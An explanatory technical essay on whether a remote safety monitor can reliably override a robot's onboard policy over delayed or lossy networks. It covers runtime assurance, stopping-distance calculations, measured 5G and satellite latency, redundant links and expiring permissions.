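# Can a remote safety monitor reliably override a robot's onboard policy over an imperfect network?

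## What it means to override a robot across a network

An override replaces or blocks an action chosen by a robot's own software. On many robots that software is an *onboard policy*, a program (often a learned model) that turns sensor readings into actions. A *remote monitor* is a program or person away from the robot that judges whether its behaviour is safe and can intervene. Both the monitor's information about the robot and its commands must cross a network that delays and reorders messages and loses some.

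Suppose a wheeled robot carries crates down a warehouse aisle. Its onboard policy turns camera images into wheel commands. A checker in a data centre receives those images, along with others from cameras on the warehouse ceiling, and can order the robot to stop. A worker steps out from behind a stack of pallets. The checker can prevent a collision only if a camera captures the worker, the image reaches the data centre, the checker recognises the danger, its order reaches the robot, and the robot brakes.

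### One override, stage by stage

Sensing can fail before any data reaches the network. The pallets hide the worker from the robot's camera, and steam or a failed lamp can keep the ceiling camera from seeing the worker too. Even a perfect image shows only where the worker was when the camera took it.

The network can delay or lose the image on its way to the data centre. *Latency* is the time a message takes to get from sender to receiver. *Jitter* is the variation in latency from one message to the next. *Packet loss* is the failure of a message to arrive at all, or to arrive in time to be used. Counting a late message as lost makes sense for a robot, because a two-second-old picture of the aisle can be useless even if it arrives intact.

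The image may then wait in a queue behind images from other robots. When its turn comes, the checker can miss the worker or raise a false alarm over a shadow.

The order to stop travels back over the same unreliable link. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding the ways a command can be unsafe: it can be omitted, issued when it does harm, sent at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for the wrong duration. A network can cause most of these failures even when the checker makes no mistake. Packet loss can drop the stop command, and latency can deliver it after the collision. Jitter can make a "resume" sent before the stop arrive after it, so the robot sets off again. Numbering the messages prevents this, provided the robot discards any order older than the last one it obeyed.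 If the message that ends a slow-down is lost, the robot stays slow for longer than intended.

The last stage, acting, can fail even when every message gets through. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the order to recover three times, as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. He had judged the hazard correctly and his radio worked, but he could control the jet only through the student, who was unconscious. At about the time of the third call, an onboard system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.

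### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of *runtime assurance*, in which a small trusted component filters the output of a controller that nobody has been able to verify. This main controller may be a person, a neural network or some other complicated program. At each moment, the filter takes the machine's state and the main controller's proposed action, and outputs the action the machine will perform. It must keep the machine within its safety limits while changing the proposed action as little as possible. This is useful for learned policies because engineers verify only the filter and its fallback, so they can retrain the policy every week without repeating that work.

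The best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller that typically halts the machine or falls back on classical control techniques, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control. The simple one is the *fallback controller*, a verified controller on the robot that brings it to a safe condition. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft flies on a complex controller, while a second one, built on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the 747's limits.

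Everything then depends on when the monitor switches. Waiting until the robot breaks a safety limit is too late, and so is waiting until it is about to. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing, so it still satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall", but no brake can save it. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the constraints now from the *safe set*, the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine within the constraints indefinitely. For the car the safe set is easy to write down. With distance *d* to the wall, speed *v* and maximum braking deceleration *a*, stopping takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the approaching car is in the safe set only while

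*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

The set depends on the fallback as much as on the situation. Worn brakes or a wet floor lower *a*, which shrinks the set. The formula also assumes that braking starts at once, but in practice the robot uses up part of *d* during the *reaction time*, which runs from when a hazard becomes observable to when the brakes respond.

The switching rule that Hobbs and colleagues give uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the main controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through; if not, the fallback controller acts. The proof is by induction. A machine that starts in the safe set stays there after an approved action because the rule has checked the result, and after a fallback action because the fallback never takes it out of the set. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the main controller. The machine would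 stay safe, though it would get little done, even if a learned policy proposed the worst available action at every step.

Calculating the whole safe set in advance may be intractable for a robot with many joints. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the path breaks no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest in an empty bay. This usually needs less computation, but it depends more on the model's accuracy, and the forecast gets less reliable the longer the manoeuvre takes.

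Switching too early is also a problem. Pilots had to accept Auto GCAS before it could save anyone, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

In a textbook Simplex design, the switch sits next to the motors. If the switch moves to a data centre, the induction no longer holds as written. The "current state" that the rule starts from is now a past state, and the rule's answer takes effect in a later state still. A remote check has to cover everything the robot might have done in between, so a *shield* (a runtime check that replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state) needs a different calculation when its observations are old. The fallback controller can stay on the robot unchanged, and the remote monitor then has to trigger it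 in time.

### What each kind of override asks of the network

A stop is the least demanding override to send over a network. It fits in one short message, and the monitor can send it repeatedly because stopping twice has the same effect as stopping once. Repetition helps when scattered messages are lost, but not when the link goes down altogether. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes such a stop on a robot arm, in which the motion command goes to zero, the joint brakes lock, and the task is left unfinished.

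But even a "stop" command requires considerable engineering. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting power immediately, braking under control and then cutting power, and braking under control with the power left on. As Gao and colleagues warn, cutting power can release a load, and a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. The monitor can send a one-word command only because the robot already stores a stopping routine suited to its body and load.

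Sometimes the robot shouldn't stop where it is, and the monitor has to choose among prepared fallbacks, such as slowing down, setting the crate on the floor, or pulling into a side bay. The message is still small, but the choice must still be right when it arrives. A bay that was empty in the monitor's last picture may have a person in it by the time the robot turns, so the robot needs a local way to reject a fallback that has become unsafe. Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, where a system that handles the more critical danger first may climb away from the ground but cross the boundary.

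Takeover is much more demanding because the remote person or program steers the robot continuously. The robot has to send images and receive commands throughout the takeover, and each command is based on an image that is already old. A correction that arrives late can push the robot further off course. For the handover, Gao and colleagues also require a defined transfer of control and a limit on how long the transfer takes. If the transfer could take longer than the remaining safety margin allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

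### When no message comes

These overrides share a weakness if the monitor has to send a message to intervene. The robot carries on unless it receives one, so it acts the same way when the link is broken as when the monitor approves.

The alternative is to require the robot to get permission before it acts. In the design of Jackson and colleagues, the main controller must submit each proposed action to a monitor, along with signed sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and no command reaches the motors until the monitor has checked that evidence. Their monitor is part of the car. If the monitor were across a network instead, a lost message would halt the robot rather than leave it unchecked. That is usually the better way to fail, but a poor link would cause needless stops, and the robot must have somewhere safe to stop. The monitor could revoke a permission only if another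 message arrived before the permission expired. Much therefore depends on how long each permission lasts and on the watchdog timer that detects when messages stop arriving.

Real systems mix the two. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (2026) describes an off-board system for self-driving forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, which makes it slow to a crawl or stop. The off-board system therefore monitors the loading area through fixed cameras and mutes the onboard safety functions while the forklift is in the trailer and no worker is near. It switches them back on when a worker steps into the area or the camera images degrade. Muting is a permission, and its safety depends on how it ends. If it lasts until a message cancels it, losing that message can leave the forklift working at full speed without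 its own protection as a person walks up. The onboard safety functions would come back on despite lost messages if the permission expired whenever the system stopped renewing it.

### Why put the monitor somewhere else

Some checks run off the robot, even though keeping them all onboard is the obvious design given all this, partly because a robot's own sensors have a limited view. Walls, payloads, workers and other vehicles block them, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the system, and cameras around the building can see past these obstacles. Quartz (2026) gives the example of a forklift that adjusts its speed based on what is around a blind corner. An off-board monitor can also track every robot in a building at once and detect when two are heading for the same junction.

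Computing capacity is another reason to run the monitor remotely, because off-board machines are less limited by power and memory than the robot is. A large model might notice that the robot has picked up the wrong crate, which simple checks on speed, force and sensor health would miss. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be at once simple enough to verify, tolerant enough to allow safe actions and sensitive enough to catch dangerous ones, because tolerance and sensitivity together require sophisticated perception. Using a large remote model gives up verifiability in the hope of gaining the other two, which is a strong argument for keeping a simpler safeguard on the robot as a backup.

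A third reason is human supervision, which the law increasingly provides for. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that safety standards for industrial and service robots already require emergency stops and human override. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation sets out a supervisor role for autonomous mobile machinery. According to CEMA, the association of Europe's agricultural machinery makers, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, describes this as a requirement for safe remote stopping.

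I find the case from independence weaker than it first looks.

 

Nesti and colleagues rightly point out that neural networks usually run on large operating systems with unpredictable timing and many openings for attackers, so a safety check that shares that software can fail along with the policy. Their remedy is to put the policy and the safety functions in two isolated partitions of a single chip, which requires no physical distance between them. Distance also doesn't ensure independence, because a checker in a data centre that relies on the robot's own camera feed will be wrong whenever that camera is wrong.

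### What a guarantee is

In this field, a guarantee is a claim that holds under stated assumptions. "The robot will stop before it reaches the worker" becomes a guarantee only with conditions attached: a ceiling camera captures the worker within a given time, the checker recognises a person in the image, the order arrives within a fixed number of milliseconds, the brakes achieve a certain deceleration with this load on this floor, and the worker walks no faster than a certain speed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine departs significantly from that model.

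The condition on the network is hard to guarantee because many networks offer only a distribution, in which most messages arrive quickly and a few arrive very late or never, whereas a brake has a worst case that engineers can measure and maintain. Knowing that 99.9% of orders arrive in time supports only a claim about probability, and doesn't show whether the failures will be spread out or all fall in the same minute. That probability can also be far from what a safety case needs. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours. A claim about the fallback controller alone, such as "once triggered, it brings the robot to rest within two metres", requires assumptions only about the brakes, the load and the floor, not the network.

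## How long an override takes, and how far the robot moves meanwhile

By the time a stop order reaches a robot, the robot has already moved since the hazard appeared, and it will move further while it brakes. Let *v* be its speed, *a* its braking deceleration and *T* the reaction time. The robot covers *vT* before the brakes respond, then another *v*²/2*a* while they work, as with the car and the wall. The distance before standstill is

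*D* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*).

For a remote override, *T* has five parts:

*T* = sensing + uplink + decision + downlink + actuation.

The uplink carries the image to the monitor, and the downlink carries the order back to the robot. Sensing time includes the wait for the next camera frame, up to 33 ms at 30 frames a second, and decision time includes any time spent in a queue.

Once it starts braking, a warehouse robot driving at 2 m/s and slowing at 2 m/s² travels 1 m before it stops. A car driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and slowing at 6 m/s² travels 16.1 m.

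| Reaction time *T* | Robot, before braking | Robot, total *D* | Car, before braking | Car, total *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 2.1 m | 18.2 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 3 m | 13.9 m | 30.0 m |
| 5 s | 10 m | 11 m | 69.4 m | 85.5 m |

With a 0.15 s delay, braking accounts for most of the stopping distance, so a faster network helps little. Cutting the delay by 50 ms shortens the distance by 10 cm for the robot and 70 cm for the car. With a 5 s delay, braking accounts for little of the distance, and the robot travels ten of its eleven metres before the brakes respond.

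These figures assume that the hazard stands still. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s keeps closing the gap until the robot stops, which takes *T* + *v*/*a*. With a reaction time of 1 s, the robot stops after 2 s. The worker covers 3 m in that time, so the robot needs 6 m of clear floor instead of 3 m.

A late stop can still reduce the harm. Suppose a child runs into the road 20 m ahead of the car. With *T* at 0.15 s, the car stops with less than 2 m to spare. With *T* at 1 s, it hits the child at about 39 km/h. With *T* at 5 s, it hits the child at the full 50 km/h, because it covers the 20 m in 1.4 s, before the order arrives.

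### Which hazards give enough warning

If a hazard appears at distance *d*, the robot would reach it after *d*/*v* at its present speed. Dividing the stopping condition by *v* shows how long that warning has to be:

*d*/*v* ≥ *T* + *v*/(2*a*).

The last term is 0.5 s for the warehouse robot and about 1.2 s for the car. No monitor, onboard or remote, can shorten it. With the three reaction times in the table, the robot needs 0.65, 1.5 or 5.5 s of warning, and the car needs 1.3, 2.2 or 6.2 s.

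Many hazards leave that much time. A camera that sees a closed road from 100 m away gives the car 7.2 s, which is enough even for the slowest loop. Two forklifts heading for the same junction at 2 m/s, each 20 m away from it, have ten seconds. A load that works loose over a minute, or a robot drifting off its route across an empty floor, leaves a person time to look twice.

The worker who steps out from behind the pallets is a harder case. If the worker appears 2 m ahead, the robot will reach them in one second unless it brakes. A loop of 0.15 s stops the robot in time, but with a loop of 1 s the robot reaches the worker just as the brakes respond. At 0.8 m no loop is fast enough, because braking alone takes a metre. If a child runs out 17 m ahead of the car, braking must begin within 67 ms. A fast onboard system might manage that, but a remote one almost certainly can't. A remote monitor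 also can't stop a gripper in time when it is closing on a hand from a few centimetres away. For hazards like these, the robot needs to react without waiting for the monitor, or move slowly enough that they can't arise.

The monitor can gain warning from a ceiling camera that sees the worker earlier. The other way is to slow down. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives the fastest safe speed when the robot can see *d* metres of clear floor:

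*v* = √(*a*²*T*² + 2*ad*) − *aT*.

With 2 m of clear floor, the warehouse robot may drive at 2.5 m/s if *T* is 0.15 s, about 1.5 m/s if *T* is 1 s, and only 0.4 m/s if *T* is 5 s. A monitor that takes 5 s can therefore protect people at blind corners only if the robot drives around those corners very slowly.

### Where the time goes

The network is often a small part of *T*. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a car that a remote operator drove over a private 5G network in Hungary. The network round trip took about 30 ms, but the full loop, including software and actuators, took about 120 ms. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured 150 to 160 ms from camera to screen in a laboratory. They estimated that a 5G link adds 18 to 20 ms to that, and short-range roadside radio 2 to 3 ms.

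*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measured longer delays in a parked car. The median for the whole loop was 498 ms over 5G and 516 ms over 4G. Over 5G, the picture took about 190 ms to get from the camera to the screen, and the operator's movement took about 311 ms to produce movement in the car. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 7 m in 498 ms, not counting the distance it covers while the operator notices a hazard and decides what to do.

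A hazard with a fixed deadline can leave little time for the network. *Robots on the Edge* (Patchou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm catching a rod that falls 1.9 m in 622 ms. A camera on a second robot films the rod with a latency of 230 ms, a program on a server detects the fall, and an order goes to the gripper. The other steps left about 80 ms for wireless communication.

Yet when they added artificial delay, catches came late or failed more often once the added delay reached about 20 ms. Variation in the other stages explains some of this. Even on the team's fastest network, the camera-to-screen time varied by about 50 ms, and the gripper's response had a standard deviation of 17 ms. Slow cases in different stages sometimes coincide, so a delay budget built from typical values has less slack than it appears to.

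The communication protocol can also multiply a small delay. With 5 ms of added latency, a gripper command took a median of 444 ms to complete when the software that talks to the robot ran on the server. Moving that software onto the robot cut the time to 374 ms. Patchou and colleagues suspect that each command involves several exchanges, each of which adds the network delay again. An engineer who measures the latency of one message and assumes that a command takes the same time would set *T* too low.

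### The same condition with reachable sets

The stopping formula handles one robot heading straight for one obstacle. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give a condition that also works for a drone among buildings. SOTER is a programming framework for Simplex-style runtime assurance. Its decision module wakes every Δ seconds, reads the robot's state *s* and computes

Reach(*s*, \*, 2Δ),

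the set of all states the robot could pass through in the next 2Δ seconds. The asterisk stands for any controller at all, so the set includes the worst things the onboard policy could do. If any part of it lies outside the safe set, the module hands control to the fallback controller.

The lookahead covers two decision periods because there can be two waits before the fallback controller acts. If the module lets the policy continue, it will not check again for Δ seconds. If it then orders a switch, the fallback controller, which also runs at intervals of up to Δ, may take another Δ to act for the first time. The robot must still be in the safe set at that moment, because the fallback's guarantee holds only if it starts from inside that set.

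Returning control to the policy requires a stricter test. The robot must first reach a smaller set of states, from which no behaviour could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ. Otherwise the module might have to take control back immediately after returning it. The proof requires a list of the actions the policy could output and a trustworthy estimate of the robot's state. In the drone example, Desai and colleagues also assume that every obstacle is known and stationary.

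If the warehouse robot is already at its top speed, the worst it can do is drive straight at the obstacle. The rule then lets the policy continue only while 2Δ*v* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*, which is the stopping formula with *T* = 2Δ.

Moving the decision module across a network lengthens the lookahead. Let *u* be the greatest possible age of an observation when the monitor makes its decision, and *w* the longest an order can take to reach the robot. The next decision comes Δ later, its order takes up to *w* to arrive, and the fallback controller may need another Δ to act. The monitor therefore has to look ahead

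*H* = *u* + 2Δ + *w*

from the moment of the observation. With a decision every 0.1 s and delays of at most 50 ms each way, *H* is 0.3 s and the warehouse robot needs 1.6 m of clear floor. If either delay can reach 1 s, *H* is 2.2 s when both do, and the robot needs 5.4 m. In an aisle that seldom has five clear metres, the fallback controller would be in charge most of the time. Desai and colleagues note that a longer decision period makes their system more conservative, and network delay does the same thing.

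If the delay has no upper bound, no finite lookahead *H* is long enough. An infinite lookahead doesn't help either, because the set would then contain every place the robot could ever reach, however badly it drove. In an ordinary building, the robot could eventually hit a wall and probably a person, so the rule would always trigger the fallback and the robot would never do any work.

One solution is a watchdog timer, covered in the next section, which uses the robot's own clock to limit the wait. The other is to choose an *H* that covers nearly all delays and accept a guarantee that holds only with some probability. How good that guarantee is depends on *tail latency*, the latency of the slowest small share of messages, such as the slowest one in 100,000.

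### The 5G target and a stationary testbed

5G has a service category for this purpose, called ultra-reliable low-latency communication. It targets a latency of 1 ms with 99.999% reliability, so one message in 100,000 may miss the deadline. A robot that receives ten messages a second would get a late one about every 2.8 hours if they were evenly spread.

The target covers only the hop through the air, not the whole control loop. Pang (2023), in *5G for industrial control systems*, quotes an industry white paper that states it for the "radio interface". Pang, a scientist at the engineering company ABB, also presented tests from February 2022 on commercially available equipment. The radios were 2 m apart, with no obstacles and no competing traffic. Pang concluded that the ultra-reliable service was "not there yet", though the network could support control loops with a cycle of around 200 ms.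 The equipment used an early release of the standard and its ordinary broadband settings, so newer products may do better.

Measurements from a complete safety function are more useful. For *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues built a small production cell in Hamburg in which robots move goods between two conveyor belts. An emergency-stop button sends its signal over a short-range wireless link and then over private 5G to a controller, which sends a command back the same way. In a 20-hour test of the 5G link, 71,757 round trips averaged 20.4 ms.

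The delay from the emergency-stop signal to the output that would act on it averaged 66.8 ms. More than 99% of responses took under 99 ms, and the slowest took 113.5 ms. The team estimated the worst case by adding the longest times they had seen in each segment of the path, which gave 149.6 ms. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers about 0.3 m in that time, so they made that the minimum safety distance from the moving parts.

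That result shows that wireless safety functions can be fast, and it is the source of the 0.15 s in the table above. But the 0.3 m is only the distance the hand moves while the signal travels. If the machine then takes another 0.3 s to stop, the hand moves a further 0.6 m. The radio conditions were also close to ideal, because none of the radio equipment moved and every device had a clear line of sight to an antenna about 7 m away.

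The response test had only 14,580 valid measurements, which also limits the claim. If none of *n* independent trials exceeds a limit, we can be 95% confident that the chance of exceeding it is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in 4,900. Supporting a claim of "one in 100,000" at the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, trials from one quiet room are weak evidence about a factory where a truck parks in front of the antenna. Adding up the segment maxima gives some margin over the slowest observed response, but a response could still take longer than that sum because each maximum is only the largest value observed.

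Other private networks have been harder to set up. In *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026), the link to a collaborative robot performed well, but results met expectations for 5G only with particular pairings of network and device. The sensor platform's original hardware didn't match the network, and in one setup the researchers had to connect the platform through the same type of modem as the robot. A safety case that cites latency figures from another 5G deployment may therefore be relying on measurements from a different modem.

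### What networks deliver to moving vehicles

When the robot is moving, the uplink becomes the weaker of the two links an override uses. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) drove loops around central Minneapolis about 70 times. They sent recorded camera images from the car to a nearby server and sent driving commands back to the car. The commands had a median delay of 17 ms, but only 64% arrived within the 20 ms that an automotive industry group specifies for remote driving.

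Images were delayed much longer. With an uncompressed feed from one camera, the median frame spent 73.5 ms in the network, and 8.7% of frames spent more than 500 ms there. Most capacity on public networks goes to downloads. The network operator that the team studied most closely averaged 527 megabits a second down and 78 up. A stop order is tiny and reaches the vehicle over the faster downlink, but the images the monitor needs to justify that order are large and must use the slower uplink. When the uplink falls behind, new frames wait on the vehicle behind old ones, so the monitor may be watching video that looks smooth but is out of date.

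In the worst periods, frame delay rose from 0.1 s to 4 s, and high delays could last more than 30 s. At 50 km/h, a car travels 56 m in 4 s and more than 400 m in 30 s.

Many of the spikes coincided with *handovers*, in which the connection passes from one base station to the next. During a handover, the average network delay of a frame rose from 48 to 89 ms, and several handovers in quick succession were more disruptive than one. On turns, Fezeu and colleagues also saw the connection switch to a new base station and back within 15 s, with no benefit.

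Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen (2025), in *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, measured the tail of the delay distribution directly. They drove around Copenhagen at up to 50 km/h with modems from two cellular operators and terminals from the satellite networks Starlink and OneWeb, sending a packet every 2 ms in each direction. The table gives one-way uplink delays for the two cellular operators. "Outage" means that at least the listed share of packets took more than half a second or never arrived.

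| Place and operator | Median | Slowest 1 in 100 | Slowest 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, operator A | 17 ms | 137 ms | 476 ms |
| City, operator B | 22 ms | 131 ms | 334 ms |
| Suburb, operator A | 15 ms | 28 ms | 115 ms |
| Suburb, operator B | 24 ms | 212 ms | 353 ms |
| Forest, operator A | 21 ms | outage | outage |
| Forest, operator B | 33 ms | outage | outage |

Operator A's median delay is only 4 ms longer in the forest than in the city, but 4% of its packets in the forest missed the half-second limit, as did 26% of operator B's. Comparing the medians therefore understates how much worse the forest is for a remotely monitored robot. In the city, a car at 50 km/h travels 24 cm during operator A's median delay and 6.6 m during its one-in-10,000 delay.

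Some places have no usable signal. On the rural route in *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* (2024), one operator's 5G was available for only 35.7% of the measurements, even though the study counted a delay as an outage only if it exceeded two seconds. A robot could slow down before entering such a place if it had a map of them or could predict them. *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured two operators' 5G networks in urban, suburban and rural areas and found that coverage indicators, such as signal strength, could not predict latency or reliability on their own.

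Aircraft in the open get better service. A drone in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) lost 0.56% of its packets over a cellular network and 0.69% over Starlink, and 95% of the Starlink latencies were under 50 ms. In central Copenhagen, where buildings hid the satellites, Starlink's downlink missed the half-second limit about 12% of the time. The drone's cellular loss rate comes from 29 lost packets out of 5,159. Repeated stop orders would have got through if those packets were lost one at a time, but if they were lost consecutively, the drone was out of reach for as long as it takes to send 29 packets.

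### Why averages mislead

The same overall rate of late messages can be harmless if they are spread out, or dangerous if they are clustered. When Fezeu and colleagues compressed the video with a modern codec, only 0.487% of frames took longer than 100 ms in total. At 30 frames a second, evenly spread late frames would come about seven seconds apart and would hardly affect the monitor, since the next frame would arrive a moment later. If each hour's late frames all came together, the monitor would lose its view for about 17 seconds. The driving tests look more like the second case. Fezeu and colleagues also warn that, despite their good result, a critical event might fall within a bad spell.

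The timing of the bad spells also matters, and it is worrying that many happened at turns and intersections. In Minneapolis, the needless handovers happened on turns. In Copenhagen, OneWeb lost its connection for more than 20 s during a right-angle turn at a junction, while Starlink repeatedly dropped out for about a second. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues saw this behaviour many times in the city. When Cauchi and colleagues drove through Modena at about 30 km/h, 5G packet delivery was close to 100% on most of the route but often dropped to around 90% at complex intersections and between tall buildings.

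Junctions are also where cars meet cyclists and pedestrians. A safety case needs the probability that an order is late when there is a hazard, which may be far higher than the average over a whole drive. None of these studies measured late orders and hazards together, so the size of the gap is unknown. I expect it to be large for road vehicles. Warehouse robots could have the same problem, since a rack that hides a worker from a camera can also block a radio signal.

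### Second links and second servers

Sending every message over two networks is the obvious remedy. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *FogROS2-PLR*, built software that does this for robots that rely on cloud computing. It sends each request through every network interface on the robot, such as Wi-Fi and 5G, to copies of the same program on different servers, and uses whichever answer comes back first. If each of *k* routes misses the deadline with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, all of them miss it with probability

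*p*ᵏ.

If two routes are each late 1% of the time and their delays are independent, both are late at once 0.01% of the time. Sending every message over both routes also avoids the delay of switching between them. Chen and colleagues cite a range of 100 ms to 10 s for an operating system to notice a failing link and move to another, and by then a car could be well past the hazard.

In a test of the software on a 50-mile drive from Sunnyvale to Berkeley, California, a laptop sent camera images over two operators' 5G networks to an object detector in the cloud. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.8 s over AT&T alone and at least 3.2 s over Verizon alone. Using both networks together lowered that threshold to 1.3 s. For a robot following a person around an office, adding a second network cut the mean time from 97 to 71 ms and the threshold for the slowest 1% from 194 to 160 ms.

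That is a big improvement on the road, but a car at 50 km/h still travels 18 m in 1.3 s before it brakes, and one request in a hundred took longer. Near Fremont, both operators' networks slowed down at the same time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is hard to meet in practice, because users can't control how internet providers route their traffic.

Even a few delays with a shared cause make a second link much less useful. Suppose each of two links is late 1% of the time, and a tenth of those delays come from something that affects both, such as a tunnel. The shared cause makes both links late 0.1% of the time, and independent delays coincide less than 0.01% of the time. The links are therefore late together about eleven times as often as the formula predicts. Adding more links through the same tunnel would barely help, because the tunnel would still make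 them all late 0.1% of the time.

How much the causes of failure overlap depends on which links an engineer pairs. In Copenhagen, Starlink and OneWeb each failed 12 to 21% of the time in the city, but both failed at once only about 2% of the time. Multiplying their separate downlink failure rates gives 2.3%, so they failed almost as if they were independent. The constellations have different orbits, and a building that blocks a satellite from one may leave a satellite from the other in view. Two cellular operators are less independent in the countryside, where Alvarez-Merino and colleagues found that their problems partly coincided and gave shared sites as one reason. They also found that sending duplicates only when radio or latency readings worsen could work almost as well as full duplication with much less traffic, though they tested this by replaying recorded data from one rural area.

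Using one mobile operator at a time and switching to another when it slows down is cheaper still. In an example from Fezeu and colleagues, this kept frame delays below 100 ms except when capacity dropped suddenly, which is when a remote monitor needs the second link.

Failures with a larger shared cause defeat all of these schemes. *On the resilience of cellular networks* (2023) models the failure of every base station within a given radius, as a storm, flood or earthquake might cause. It treats isolated failures separately, and users seldom notice those because neighbouring stations cover the gap. A satellite link might survive the wider failure. Closer to the robot, both modems may run from one battery, and both servers may receive the same image from one dirty camera.

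## Making the robot stop when the monitor falls silent

A network that can lose any message can lose a stop order and every repeat of it. The robot can confirm that the order arrived, but the network can lose the confirmation too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Designers therefore can't guarantee that a stop order will arrive, or that the monitor will receive confirmation if it does. They can still guarantee that the robot stops when messages cease, by letting it move only while it keeps receiving them.

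### Two generals and one robot

In the Two Generals problem, the generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy army and must either both attack or both retreat. They can communicate only by carrier pigeon, and any pigeon may get lost. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), Jim Gray described the problem in 1978 and it became widely known, though it had already appeared under another name.

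Suppose the first general proposes an attack. He won't attack until he hears that the proposal arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general won't attack alone either, and he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, so he waits for a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* shows that no fixed number of these rounds is enough.

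The proof starts with a protocol that always produces agreement and a case in which both generals attack, then works backwards from the last message that got through. If that message had been lost, its sender would have seen the same events and still attacked. The other general would have attacked too, because the protocol always produces agreement. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, so the generals would attack even if every pigeon got lost. A protocol can therefore guarantee agreement only if the outcome is fixed in advance.

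In the warehouse, a worker may want to enter the aisle through a gate. Ideally, the gate unlocks if the robot stops, and the robot stops only if the gate will unlock, so that it never stops needlessly. No exchange of messages over a lossy network can guarantee both.

Randomising the protocol reduces the risk of disagreement only slowly. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) studies a randomised protocol by Varghese and Lynch that lowers this risk to 1/*R* after *R* rounds of messages. Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can get it below 1/(*R* + 1). With a round every 50 ms, reducing the risk to one in a million would take nearly 14 hours.

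These results allow for the worst possible pattern of losses, but repeating a command works well when losses are scattered. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a hazard scenario from Amazon Robotics in which radio interference blocks an emergency stop command and the robot's watchdog doesn't trip. In the proposed remedy, which is still in development, the robot acknowledges each safety command within 10 ms, and the sender retransmits up to three times if it receives no acknowledgment. The requirement is 100% delivery within 50 ms. If each of the four attempts fails independently 1% of the time, all four fail once in 100 million commands. But 50 ms of continuous interference blocks all four, so 100% delivery can be a target for tests but not a guarantee.

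### A permission that runs out

Alternatively, the robot can be stopped by default and allowed to move only while it holds an *expiring permission*, an authorisation that lapses at a set time unless the monitor renews it. The monitor stops the robot by not renewing the permission, so stopping doesn't depend on a message getting through the network.

Computer scientists call such a permission a *lease*. In *Leases*, Cary Gray and David Cheriton (1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. They observed that with leases, ordinary failures such as a crash or a broken link affect performance but not correctness, and that short leases keep the effect small. A robot loses working time when a renewal is lost, and a short lease limits how far it can drive after the monitor withdraws permission.

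Suppose each permission lasts for a time *L* from the moment of issue, and the clocks of the monitor and the robot differ by at most *ε*. If the monitor issues its last permission at time *t*, the robot begins to stop no later than

*t* + *L* + *ε*.

Latency and packet loss don't appear in this bound. Losing some of the permissions can only make the robot stop sooner.

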